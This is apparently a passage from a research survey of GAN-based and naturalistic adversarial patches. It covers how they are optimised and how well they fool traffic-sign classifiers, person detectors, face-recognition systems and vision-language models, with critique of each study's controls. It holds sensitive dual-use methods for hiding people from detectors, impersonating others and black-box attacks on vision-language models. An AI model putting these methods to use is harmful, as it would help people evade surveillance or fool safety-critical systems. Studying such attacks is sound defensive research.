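To measure transfer, Liu and colleagues made patches against seven traffic-sign classifiers and tested each set on all seven. Patches made against a large network, VGG16, reduced the accuracy of a smaller one, VY, to 1.6%, compared with 12.5% for patches made against VY itself. They conclude that a more capable source model produces stronger patches. A simpler explanation is that VY is easier to fool, since its accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 12.5% whichever model the patches were made against, while VGG16's fell only to between 15.6% and 37.5%.

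### Learning from a single photograph

PS-GAN needs a large collection of photographs and seeds. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (Luo, Bai and Zhao, 2020) trains a generator on only the photograph to be attacked. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) extends that work.

Their patch imitates the part of the photograph it covers. The method uses Grad-CAM to choose the patch's position, then makes copies of the photograph at several sizes, from very small to full size. Each size has its own generator and discriminator. The generator for the smallest size produces a crude patch from random noise. The next one enlarges that patch, adds noise and refines it, and so on up to full size. Once a generator is trained, its weights stay fixed while the next one trains.

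At each size, the loss is

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_rec + γ · L_tv

L_rec is the squared difference between the patch and the part of the photograph it replaces, and L_tv is total variation. In the version that Luo and colleagues describe, the discriminator's input includes the area around the patch, so it can penalise a visible edge. The discriminator and the reconstruction term therefore both favour a patch that blends into the photograph.

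A discriminator can learn local texture from the many small regions of a single photograph, though it can't learn what pictures in general look like. The drawback is that each photograph needs its own set of networks.

Bai and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet photographs and made 1,000 patches for each. The patches were 40 by 40 pixels in a 299 by 299 pixel image, just under 2% of the area, and 99.58% of them fooled the network they were made against. They also compared their method with three others, using one network that the attacker knew and two that the attacker did not:

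| Method | Known network (Inception V3) | MNASNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 56.94% | 72.59% | 97.20% |
| Karmon and colleagues | 48.33% | 83.30% | 99.00% |
| PS-GAN | 88.01% | 83.54% | 99.50% |
| Single-image patches | 99.58% | 83.68% | 99.25% |

The results for the unknown networks are suspicious. The patches of Karmon and colleagues fooled the network they were made for on fewer than half of the images, but they fooled GoogLeNet, which the attack had never used, on 99%. On MNASNet, three different methods scored within half a point of each other. A likely explanation is that these two networks misclassified most of the test images for some other reason, such as how the images were prepared or the mere presence of a patch in that position. The comparison includes neither a neutral patch nor unpatched photographs, so it cannot rule this out.

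The user study gives clearer results. On 102 answer sheets, participants marked every image that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. They marked 12.15% of the natural photographs, 36.96% of those with single-image patches, 89.90% of those with PS-GAN patches and 93.63% of those with patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues. People noticed PS-GAN's patches almost as often as ones made with no concern for appearance. This fits the conflict in PS-GAN's loss, but the test was also unfavourable to the method, because PS-GAN's doodles are supposed to be visible and look like ordinary graffiti, while the study tested whether participants could see a patch at all.

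For a physical test, Bai and colleagues photographed five street signs from the front at a distance of one metre, trained on those photographs and stuck the printed patches on the signs. The classifier failed to recognise the sign in 60 of 162 later photographs (37%). Matching a patch to its surroundings is harder outdoors, because the printed colours and the sign do not change in quite the same way as the light changes.

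### A billboard for a moving car

Kong, Guo and colleagues designed PhysGAN in 2020 to produce a single picture for a roadside sign or billboard that would keep misleading a driving model as the car approached and the sign grew and shifted in the camera's view. The model turned camera images into steering angles, so the attack aimed for a large error in the angle rather than a wrong label. The generator learned from short stretches of driving video, and a discriminator kept the picture close to the sign's original design.

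Restricting the attack to a billboard also makes it physically possible. A perturbation like AdvGAN's would have to alter the sky and the road as well.

### A conditional GAN with no discriminator

Some later methods with "GAN" in their titles have dropped the discriminator. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe their patch method as a conditional GAN, but the loss they state is

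L_adv + L_patch + L_perc

L_adv is low when the target model predicts the attacker's chosen label. L_patch is the pixel distance between the patch and its seed, and L_perc is the distance between their features in a fixed VGG16 network. None of these terms comes from a discriminator, and the published training procedure updates only the generator. The generator receives only the seed patch as input, so it isn't conditional in the usual sense. The chosen label enters through the loss, so a new label would require new training.

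The attack's "black-box" label is also doubtful. Training follows the gradient of L_adv, which depends on a classifier's output. If that classifier is the target model, the attacker needs its gradients, and if it is a substitute, the attack relies on transfer. The paper says that a substitute network computes the Grad-CAM map, but not which network supplies the gradient of L_adv.

Kazoom and colleagues tested two patch sizes on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The smaller patch covers 2% of the image and the larger one 8%. The ranges below cover six ImageNet classifiers and three traffic-sign classifiers:

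| Images and patch size | Placed by Grad-CAM | Placed in the centre | Placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 33.4–99.7% | 4.8–98.0% | 2.7–29.5% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 99.6–100.0% | 50.5–83.9% | 8.7–87.9% |
| Traffic signs, 32 by 32 | 89.5–97.1% | 41.5–95.1% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Traffic signs, 64 by 64 | 95.0–98.5% | 77.0–96.3% | 3.7–36.3% |

Success depended heavily on where the patch was placed. On ResNet-50, the smaller patch succeeded 97.8% of the time at the position selected by Grad-CAM and about 5% of the time elsewhere. However, Grad-CAM did not always select the best position. On another network, the smaller patch succeeded 98.0% of the time in the centre but only 33.4% of the time at the Grad-CAM position.

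The exact figures need caution because the main text counts only the chosen label as a success, while the appendix counts any wrong label. For what appears to be the same network and patch size, the main results give 79.89% for central placement and the appendix gives 99.89%. The paper also lists PS-GAN as a targeted attack with a 95% success rate, although Liu and colleagues designed it to be untargeted.

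Kazoom and colleagues' appendix reports an ablation that serves as an unintended control. They removed the terms of the loss in turn, and one version kept only L_patch. A generator trained on that term alone should just copy the seed, yet its patches were counted as successful 35.5% to 42.3% of the time. Much of the effect may therefore come from covering part of the image with any picture of that kind, as with PS-GAN's fruit.

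The attack succeeded about 75% of the time with L_adv alone and between 97.9% and 99.99% of the time with the full loss. Adding restrictions on appearance appeared to strengthen the attack, as in AdvGAN's ablation. Kazoom and colleagues got this effect without a discriminator, so AdvGAN's gain may also have had little to do with the discriminator itself.

The paper gives little evidence that its patches look realistic. It counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends into the scene, but does not report how many patches passed. It leaves printed patches to future work.

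### The case against the discriminator

In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues argue for leaving out the discriminator. Their patch is a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, which leaves the number or symbol in the middle untouched. They give three reasons. First, GANs converge slowly because the generator and discriminator have to reach a balance. Second, the generator is trained on both the discriminator's loss and the attack loss, and their gradients often conflict, which makes training unstable. Third, a fixed ring gives the generator little room to resolve this conflict, whereas an ordinary patch could change its shape or position.

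These networks are unstable to train in practice. In the supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (2019), Liu and colleagues list the measures they needed to keep training stable, including a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty and different optimisers for the two networks. Sharif and colleagues had to rescale their gradients and stop training early.

But removing the discriminator doesn't remove the conflict between looking ordinary and misleading the classifier. Ji and colleagues replace the discriminator with handwritten terms. Some compare the ring's colours with those of the sign, and others compare its texture. These terms also pull against the attack, so the method needs a schedule for introducing them. The weight on texture is multiplied by a gate:

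g = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 · (12 − ΔE)))

ΔE measures how different two colours look to a person, and the researchers treat differences above 10 as clearly noticeable. The gate on the texture terms is about 0.02 when the ring differs from the sign by 13, so texture hardly counts. The gate rises to 0.5 at a difference of 12 and about 0.98 at 11. The generator therefore matches the colour first and the texture afterwards. The texture terms also start with a low weight that rises over the first 600 training steps.

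Handwritten loss terms are a reasonable choice for this patch because its match with the rim of the sign is easy to measure as a difference in colour and texture. Sharif and colleagues found it much harder to write a term for looking like glasses that someone might buy, and a discriminator with thousands of examples is more useful there. A third option is to use a seed patch, but this makes the result depend on one picture.

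The ring's best success rates over 100 rounds of training ranged from 80.1% to 92.0% against four traffic-sign classifiers. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues chose the altered signs that had transferred best, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The prints fooled the classifier they were made against 78.3% of the time and the other three 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. All four classifiers recognised the unaltered signs under the same conditions, so printing and photography alone did not cause the errors, but they did not test an ordinary coloured ring for comparison.

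Ji and colleagues judged stealth by image statistics and did not survey people. The ring had an SSIM score of 0.929, while the plainly visible patch of Brown and colleagues scored 0.959. SSIM mostly reflects how much of the image has changed, so it is weak evidence of whether a driver would notice the ring. Ji and colleagues also did not train the same generator with a discriminator, which would have shown whether leaving the discriminator out helped.

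## Finding natural-looking patches in a pretrained generator

An attacker can skip training a generator by downloading one that already produces realistic images and searching its latent codes for a patch. Flaws in the generated image, which undermined some of the whole-image attacks, matter less here. Even if the patch shows a badly formed dog, the person wearing it is still plainly a person, so a detector that misses them has made a mistake.

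### The search step by step

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, looked for pictures that hide their wearer from a person detector. (The lead author is not the Hu of the AMT-GAN paper.) They mostly used BigGAN, which turns 120 numbers and a class label into a 128 by 128 pixel image, and asked it for dogs. They also tried a StyleGAN2 trained on anime faces. The search goes as follows:

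1. Draw each number in the code z at random from a standard normal distribution, as in the generator's own training.
2. Generate the patch P = G(z).
3. Use the detector to find the people in a batch of eight photographs, and paste the patch onto each person's clothing.
4. Run the detector on the patched photographs and compute the loss.
5. Follow the gradient back through the detector and the generator to the code, and change the code to lower the loss.
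6. Clip any number in the code that has gone out of range, then return to step 2.

The loss is

L = L_det + 0.1 · L_tv

L_tv is the total variation of the patch, and minimizing it discourages speckle. For each box it proposes, the detector estimates the probability that the box contains any object (the objectness) and the probability that the object is a person. L_det is the highest product of these two probabilities in each photograph, averaged over the batch. If one box in a photograph scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and another scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, only the first affects L_det until its score falls below the second's.

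The update to the code is

z ← κ(z − η∇L)

where η is the step size and κ moves any entry outside the range from −τ to τ back to the nearest end of that range. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would raise the loss.) Suppose the code is (0.8, −1.9, 0.3), the gradient is (2, 5, −1), η = 0.1 and τ = 2. The step gives

(0.8 − 0.2, −1.9 − 0.5, 0.3 + 0.1) = (0.6, −2.4, 0.4)

and clipping changes this to (0.6, −2, 0.4). In practice they used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each entry according to its recent gradients.

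Clipping should keep the code in the region where the generator produces realistic images. A lower τ gives more natural but weaker patches. However, the default was τ = 50, and a sample from a standard normal distribution falls outside ±4 only about once in 16,000 times. A limit of 50 allows codes quite unlike any used to train the generator, so it does little by itself to keep the patches realistic.

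### Results on person detectors

Hu and colleagues measured average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over object classes, but here the only class is "person". The researchers treated each detector's output on the unpatched photographs as the correct answer, so mAP without a patch is 100%.

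They used 614 photographs of pedestrians to make the patches and 288 others to test them. Five of the six detectors belong to YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in one pass. The sixth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions and then classifies them. The table gives mAP in per cent, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks:

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
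|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 69.63 | 74.93 | 66.45 | 72.48 | 59.66 | 65.40 |
| Plain grey | 72.66 | 74.17 | 67.52 | 66.52 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| Random | 75.03 | 73.75 | 78.91 | 76.71 | 75.74 | 73.00 |
| GAN patch made against the same detector | 12.06 | 34.93 | 10.02 | 22.63 | 8.67 | 42.47 |
| GAN patch made against YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 37.79 | 21.69 | 46.80 | 8.67 | 59.97 |
| GAN patch made against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together | 49.42 | 35.46 | 25.29 | 51.71 | 18.51 | 61.28 |
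| Pixel-optimised patch | 2.13 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

The GAN patch made to attack YOLOv4-tiny lowered that detector's mAP to 8.67%. A plain white rectangle lowered it to 59.66%, so about 40 of the 91 points lost required no adversarial search.

The pixel-optimised patch, which Thys and colleagues published in 2019, was stronger on every detector, and the gap may be larger than it looks. YOLOv4 appeared a year later, so if Hu and colleagues tested the original patch, its 3.25% on YOLOv4-tiny is a transfer result, while the 8.67% is for a patch made with that detector's own gradients.

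The GAN patches transferred unevenly between detectors. The patch made against YOLOv4-tiny worked fairly well on YOLOv3-tiny, but on Faster R-CNN it was hardly better than a grey rectangle. A patch made against three detectors together did slightly worse on each of the other three than the patch made against YOLOv4-tiny alone.

Larger patches were much more effective. At a scale of 0.3 relative to the person, the patch cut YOLOv4-tiny's mAP to 1.64%. The mAP was 17.27% at a scale of 0.2 and 74.60% at 0.1, and the patch had almost no effect at 0.05. People who filled more than a fifth of the photograph were usually harder to hide than those who appeared smaller, although this reversed at a patch scale of 0.1.

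The choice of picture also affected how well the patch worked. A peacock patch made to attack YOLOv4-tiny lowered mAP to 25.16%, while three anime-face patches lowered it only to between 34.34% and 40.24%. An attacker who wants a particular subject may therefore have to accept a much weaker patch.

For a physical test, they printed the YOLOv4-tiny patch on a T-shirt at 40 by 30 centimetres. The wearer stood about two metres from the camera, beside someone in an ordinary shirt, and both moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the patch wearer 23.80% of the time in a laboratory, 24.49% in a living room, 38.46% in a hallway, 43.14% on grass and 44.33% on a balcony. They did not test a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from having any large picture on the chest.

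### Is the latent space too narrow?

A printed patch has to survive rotation, creases and partial covering. The usual remedy is to apply such changes at random while making the patch, as Athalye and colleagues did for their turtle. Hu and colleagues tried this with six changes separately and then with all of them together. The table compares two patches for each change, both tested with the change applied:

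| Change applied in testing | mAP, patch made without any changes | mAP, patch made with this change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the image plane | 13.42% | 10.16% |
| Crease | 12.77% | 15.03% |
| Blur | 12.92% | 15.07% |
| Rotation out of the plane | 26.25% | 27.77% |
| Shift in position | 30.15% | 31.63% |
| Partial covering | 34.92% | 37.25% |
| All six | 63.37% | 60.44% |

Optimizing a patch to withstand a single transformation helped only for rotation in the image plane. Optimizing for all six transformations at once lowered mAP by three points to 60.44%, which is still close to the 64.74% measured with a grey rectangle and no transformations.

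Hu and colleagues suggest that the latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that works under all conditions. This is plausible, because a 128 by 128 pixel patch has 49,152 colour values, while BigGAN's latent vector has only 120 numbers. Pixel-by-pixel methods can put a useful detail anywhere in the patch, but this search can use only details that occur in the images of dogs BigGAN generates.

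A narrow space cannot fully explain this, though. For five of the six changes, the patch made without the change withstood it better than the patch made with it. Both searches used the same generator, so the search that included the change could have found the better patch but didn't. The differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them, but other results also suggest that the searches missed better patches. A patch made against YOLOv3-tiny cut YOLOv3's mAP to 28.81%, while one made using YOLOv3's own gradients cut it only to 34.93%. On a second set of photographs, of people running, walking and dancing, a patch made from the original pedestrian photographs cut mAP to 0.51%, compared with 7.92% for one made from the second set. The researchers had started these searches from different codes, and the starting point may have mattered more than the choice of photographs.

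Another possibility is that no patch of this size could survive all six changes. Testing a pixel-optimised patch under the same conditions would help distinguish between the explanations, but they report no such test.

### Replacing gradients with an evolution strategy

Step 5 of the search requires the detector's gradients. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, replaced them with an estimate that uses only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. Their evolution strategy adds n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ to the current code, scaled by a small number σ. It generates a patch from each altered code, measures the loss Lᵢ for each patch, and estimates the gradient as

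(1/nσ) · Σ Lᵢεᵢ

In an example with a single-entry code, σ = 0.1 and two trials, raising the entry by 0.1 (ε = 1) gives a loss of 0.6, and lowering it by 0.1 (ε = −1) gives 0.4. The gradient estimate is (0.6 − 0.4) / (2 × 0.1) = 1, which is positive, so the loss rises with the entry and the search should lower the entry. The estimate is noisy when there are many entries and few trials, but the errors partly cancel over many rounds.

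Lapid and colleagues also used BigGAN, with a clipping limit of 10. Their patches still tended to become abstract, so they added a loss term from an ordinary image classifier to keep each patch recognisable as its intended class. The attacker can run this classifier locally. They used up to 110 trials per round for 1,000 rounds and counted this as 110,000 queries. The method averages each trial's loss over a set of photographs, so it may send many more images than that to the detector.

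Each patch covered a quarter of the person's box. The table gives average precision for people, and the evolution-strategy column shows the best of eight settings:

| Detector | No patch | Evolution strategy, latent code | Best other black-box attack | Gradients, latent code | Gradients, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 41.6% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 47.1% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
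| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 53.5% | 36.1% | 25.6% |
| SSD-L | 72.4% | 37.2% | 61.9% | 35.9% | 43.7% |
| L-DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

Two of the other black-box attacks help show why the method works. In tests by Hu and colleagues, an evolution strategy applied directly to the pixels left Tiny-YOLOv3 at 77.7% at best, about the same as a random patch. A hundred or so trials reveal very little about which way to move in a space of nearly 200,000 pixel values, but they can give a usable estimate for the 120 latent values. Random search in the same latent space left the detector at 68.2%, so searching the smaller space was not enough without the gradient estimate.

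On L-DETR, which is built on a transformer, both gradient attacks did almost 30 points worse than the black-box method. This is odd, because an attacker with full access can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Lapid and colleagues ran the gradient attacks with their published default settings, which probably didn't suit this detector. Their own method was also sensitive to its settings here, with results from 57.3% to 77.7%. L-DETR appears to be the most resistant of the five detectors, since patches made against the other four left it between 76.7% and 80.2%.

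In a survey of 40 people, these patches scored an average of 72.3% for naturalness, compared with 59.6% for Hu and colleagues' patches. But the survey included only three patches per method, and the individual scores for Hu and colleagues' patches ranged from 25% to 100%. All the detection tests were digital.

### Flowers that work on any photograph

Against classifiers, an attacker can pursue the more ambitious goal of making one patch that forces the same wrong label onto every photograph. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, pursued this goal with images of flowers, which look unremarkable on a shirt or a hat. They trained a small Wasserstein GAN on 945 flower pictures from an image search and then kept it fixed.

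Their search draws a random code, generates a flower, removes its background and pastes it into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs. The loss is

ℓ(x′, y_target) − λ · ℓ(x′, y_source)

where ℓ(x′, y) is low when the classifier gives the patched photograph x′ the label y. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the classifier towards the chosen wrong label and away from the correct one. Each step moves every entry of the code by 0.01, and after 20 steps the search starts again from a new code unless the flower has succeeded. No entry can move more than 0.2 from its random starting value. That keeps the code close to the region that training covered, without any clipping, and makes the method partly a matter of drawing many flowers until one is nearly adversarial already.

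Doan and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs to find the flowers, then tested four of the flowers on all 50,000 validation images. The flowers produced the chosen labels 94.14% to 95.13% of the time on three networks. One flower worked 91.76% to 96.52% of the time at nine positions, whereas the single-photograph patches of Karmon and colleagues could fail after a shift of one pixel.

The flowers covered 10% to 20% of the image. As a control, the researchers pasted 256 randomly chosen flowers that covered about 20% into 1,000 photographs. The classifier's error rate, which counts any wrong label, rose from 21.1% to 30.49%. Covering part of the photograph with a flower therefore explains little of the targeted attacks' success.

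The choice of labels may have helped, however. Three of the four were custard apple, artichoke and pineapple, and a flower can look like an artichoke, so the classifier may be recognising a second object more than making an inexplicable mistake. But resemblance cannot explain every result. In a face-recognition test, a flower made the classifier identify other people as Barack Obama up to 97.28% of the time, and in a test on small images with ten classes, a flower produced the label "car" 90.12% of the time.

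Transfer was weaker, even though any wrong label counted as a success. A flower made against SqueezeNet, a small network, caused the more accurate WideResNet50 to misclassify 36% of photographs, not far above the rate for random flowers. Flowers made against WideResNet50 misled other networks more than 60% of the time. Doan and colleagues conclude that patches from more accurate networks transfer better. However, as in the PS-GAN experiments, the weaker networks may simply be easier to mislead.

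They also printed the flowers and filmed them with a phone. The classifiers gave the chosen label in more than 90% of frames. In a survey of 250 people on whether the patches looked natural, 90.0% of votes on these flowers were favourable, compared with 12.0% for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method.

The natural-looking flower patches lost much of their effect when they covered less than about 10% of the image. When the team let the attack also change the generator's weights, patches covering 2% of the image succeeded, but they no longer looked like flowers.

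### Face patches and the argument about transfer

The clearest evidence that a generator can improve transfer comes from face recognition. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), Xiao, Gao and colleagues (not the group that designed AdvGAN) filled an area shaped like a spectacle frame with part of a face generated by StyleGAN2. They searched for a latent code that made a substitute model match the attacker to a chosen victim, then tested the patch on models they had not used in the search. The patch doesn't look like real spectacles because it was designed for transfer rather than disguise.

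The table shows how often patches made with the ArcFace model achieved the match on a set of high-quality portraits. The last two columns are commercial services:

| Content of the frame area | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | AliYun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own features, pasted in | 47.25% | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 100% | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.00% | 6.50% |
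| Optimised pixels, starting from the victim's face | 100% | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
| Latent search, face generator | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

The first row is a useful control, in which the victim's features were cut out of a photograph and pasted onto the attacker. This worked at least as well on the unseen models as optimising pixels from the attacker's face, although the optimised pixels had a perfect success rate against ArcFace. Latent search did better than both on the unseen models. When FaceNet was the substitute, however, latent search had no clear advantage, and pixels optimised from the victim's face transferred better to most models.

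Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of pixel patches to overfitting, in which the search exploits quirks of the substitute that other models don't share. They cite two results as evidence. Starting from the victim's face improved transfer, although the search could in principle have reached the same patches from either face. Also, as they allowed larger pixel changes, transfer rose and then fell, peaking at a change of about 40 on the 255-step brightness scale.

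Suppose a model's response to a patch has two parts, one that most face-recognition models share and one peculiar to that model. On the substitute model, patch A gains 1 point from the shared part and 5 from the peculiar part, while patch B gains 4 and 1. A search on the substitute picks A, with 6 points to 5, but on another model A is worth about 1 and B about 4. If the generator can't produce A, the search returns B instead. Limiting the search to patches the generator can produce therefore helps if it excludes mostly patches like A.

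How well the patches transfer depends on what the generator draws. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the face generator with a StyleGAN2 trained on cars, the patches still fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but transferred to CosFace and FaceNet only 9.5% and 10.75% of the time. Optimised pixels transfer far better than that, so a small search space does not improve transfer by itself. Face-recognition models presumably respond similarly to eyes and eyebrows because they all learned to compare them, but there is no reason to expect them to respond similarly to parts of cars.

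The search space can also be too small. With StyleGAN2's original 512-number code, the search fooled even ArcFace only 41.75% of the time. The success rate rose to 100% when the researchers let a separate code control each layer of the generator, giving the search many more numbers to adjust.

The same argument may explain why Hu and colleagues' dog patches transferred no better than the pixel patch. There is little reason to expect different person detectors to respond similarly to a dog's fur, or different face-recognition models to respond similarly to a car. None of these studies tested this explanation by searching for a patch in a generator that produces images of clothed people.

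The face patches also helped attackers avoid being recognised as themselves. On the same portraits, the success rate against Face++ rose from 16.25% with optimised pixels to 79.75% with the face generator. A randomly generated face might have produced some of this increase by giving the attacker someone else's features, but Xiao and colleagues did not report that control.

In their physical test, one volunteer wore printed frames and tried to impersonate three people. Similarity to the victim was clearly higher than with optimised pixels in four of the six combinations of victim and model, and about equal in the other two. They report similarity scores but not how often the models would have accepted the match.

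### Pretrained generators compared with trained ones

In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner compared a fixed generator with one that learns to generate images and attack the detector, YOLOv3, at the same time. Their task was harder than hiding a person with a patch on a shirt, because the patch stayed at one position in the photograph and had to suppress the detection of every object around it.

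The joint training used DCGAN, an early and fairly small GAN, with 1,385 pictures of flowers. Updating the generator only with the usual GAN loss produced distorted patches that did not affect the detection of objects around them. Adding a second update in each round, using the detector's loss, produced recognisable flowers that affected the detector, though the type of flower kept changing during training.

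With the fixed generators, the flowers grew darker as the search went on, and one BigGAN patch turned completely black while still hiding a nearby person. Random changes to brightness, contrast and noise during the search largely fixed this. Geometric changes had mostly made Hu and colleagues' patches worse, so the benefit depends on the kind of change.

The researchers then made universal patches and tested them on 45 photographs:

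| Patch | mAP, all classes | Average precision, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% |
| Black square | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Pixel-optimised | 3.4% | 28.4% |
| Fixed BigGAN, three versions | 3.8–4.4% | 32.0–41.8% |
| Fixed DCGAN | 3.8% | 41.2% |
| DCGAN trained jointly with the attack | 3.9% | 46.0% |

The mAP column cannot be used to rank the methods, because a black square alone lowered mAP almost as much as the patches did. The scores for people are more informative: the fixed generators beat the jointly trained one, and the pixel-optimised patch beat all of them.

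BigGAN also gave the most realistic patches, but it is a larger network trained on far more data. Comparing the two uses of DCGAN is fairer, and there the fixed generator led by about five points on 45 photographs. This is weak evidence that keeping the weights fixed makes a stronger patch. The practical case for fixed weights is better. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not train BigGAN jointly because of the computation required, but anyone can search the published version for patches.

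### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Most of these experiments used detectors from 2020 or earlier. Tests on newer models are rare, although Hu and colleagues' method is still a common point of comparison and a benchmark of defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), cites it. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, released in 2023 and 2024. The natural-looking patches cut mAP to 25.47% on YOLOv8 and 24.12% on YOLOv9. Thys and colleagues' method cut it to 16.24% and 15.78%, and the paper's new attack, which optimises pixels, cut it to 7.42% and 6.95%.

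These detectors are therefore no harder to attack in this way than YOLOv3, for which Hu and colleagues reported 34.93%. But Yan and colleagues give no result for a blank patch, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from covering the person. Their figures for the method on older detectors are identical to the original ones, which suggests they copied those and ran only the newer tests themselves.

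Recent work shows that newer detectors remain vulnerable to patches in general. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports successful attacks on YOLOv10. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a strong effect on convolutional detectors and a substantial one on YOLOS, which uses a transformer. Neither attack tests GAN patches. Researchers have also used diffusion models to make natural-looking patches. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several such attacks on YOLO detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR.

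There appears to be no published test of a GAN-generated patch on a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. The nearest work, *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses patches of noise. The attack divides an image into squares and blacks out each one in turn to find which changes the answer most. It replaces that square with noise, tries small random changes, and keeps adjusting the noise in the directions that push the answer's meaning away from the original. If this is not enough, it goes on to the next square.

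Their attacker sees only the model's text, not its confidence scores, but can still optimise a similarity score between two answers. Lapid and colleagues' evolution strategy also needs only one score per trial, so it could in principle search a GAN's latent space in the same way. It is unknown whether patches of dogs or flowers generated by BigGAN would mislead such a model.

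## Using generated patches to find a model's mistaken associations

A patch that depicts something recognizable can help people repair the target model. If a picture of coloured circles makes a classifier label a bee as a fly, the classifier may have learned to associate coloured circles with flies. A patch of bright noise may cause the same error but doesn't help people identify such an association.

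In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made patches to find a model's mistaken associations. They wanted features that a person could describe and that worked on many photographs, since a feature that works on only one reveals little about the model in general. They were inspired by the ringlet butterfly, which stuns predators with eye-like spots on its wings.

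### Editing BigGAN's internal layers

Hu and colleagues found their dog patches by changing the code that goes into BigGAN. Casper and colleagues mainly change the numbers that BigGAN computes partway between the code and the finished image. They tried three kinds of attack:

- A patch is a generated square that covers a sixteenth of a photograph.
- A region attack starts from an image that BigGAN has generated and replaces the numbers in a square area of one internal layer. The later layers then draw the altered image.
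- A free-form patch comes from a region attack. The researchers subtract the original image from the altered one, smooth the difference and cut out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. They can then paste that shape onto any photograph.

The square patches generally worked best. In every case the attacker looks for the change δ to BigGAN's internal numbers that minimises

E[ℓ(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))]

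Here A builds the attacked image from a source image x, a transformation t and a location l, and the average runs over all three. C is the target model, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The target class y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that C gives it. R controls the appearance of the attacked image a:

R(a) = λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · ℓ_D(p) + λ₃ · H(C′(p)) − λ₄ · ℓ(C′(p), y)

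TV is total variation, and p is the patch on its own, enlarged to the size of a full image. The other three terms disguise the patch:

- ℓ_D is the usual penalty for patches that the discriminator, here BigGAN's own, rates as fake.
- H is the entropy of the answer from a second classifier, C′. If C′ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, the entropy is about 6.9. If it gives one class 95% and another 5%, the entropy is about 0.2. This term therefore favours patches that look like one particular thing.
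- The last term stops that thing from being the target class. If C′ gives the target class a probability of 0.9, ℓ is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Because of the minus sign, the second patch has the lower total.

The search itself determines what the patch depicts. One patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" looked like a crane, though Casper and colleagues also saw some resemblance to a pufferfish in its colours and markings. They suspect that shrinking such a patch hides the crane's details and makes the pufferfish markings more prominent.

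### Seven versions of the attack

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack to find out which parts of the method matter. The first was the full method, and the next three each left out one of the disguise terms. The fifth used the generator without any disguise terms, and the sixth used the disguise terms but optimised pixels directly. The seventh optimised pixels without the disguise terms, which is essentially the method of Brown and colleagues.

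For each version, they chose target classes at random and generated patches until they had 250 that the target model, given the patch alone, did not assign to the target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the model's confidence in the target class.

The pixel-optimised patches of the seventh version were the least effective, which is unexpected because Hu and colleagues found pixel optimisation stronger against person detectors. The selection rule may partly explain this result, because it discards patches that the model assigns to the target class, and these may include some of the strongest. The pixel method had the third-lowest pass rate of the seven.

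Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, gave an average confidence of only 0.0024. Adding a second object to the scene therefore explains little of the adversarial patches' effect.

To estimate how realistic the patches were, the researchers measured how confidently another classifier recognised what each one depicted. The full method and the version without the discriminator scored best, so the discriminator seems to have added little here too.

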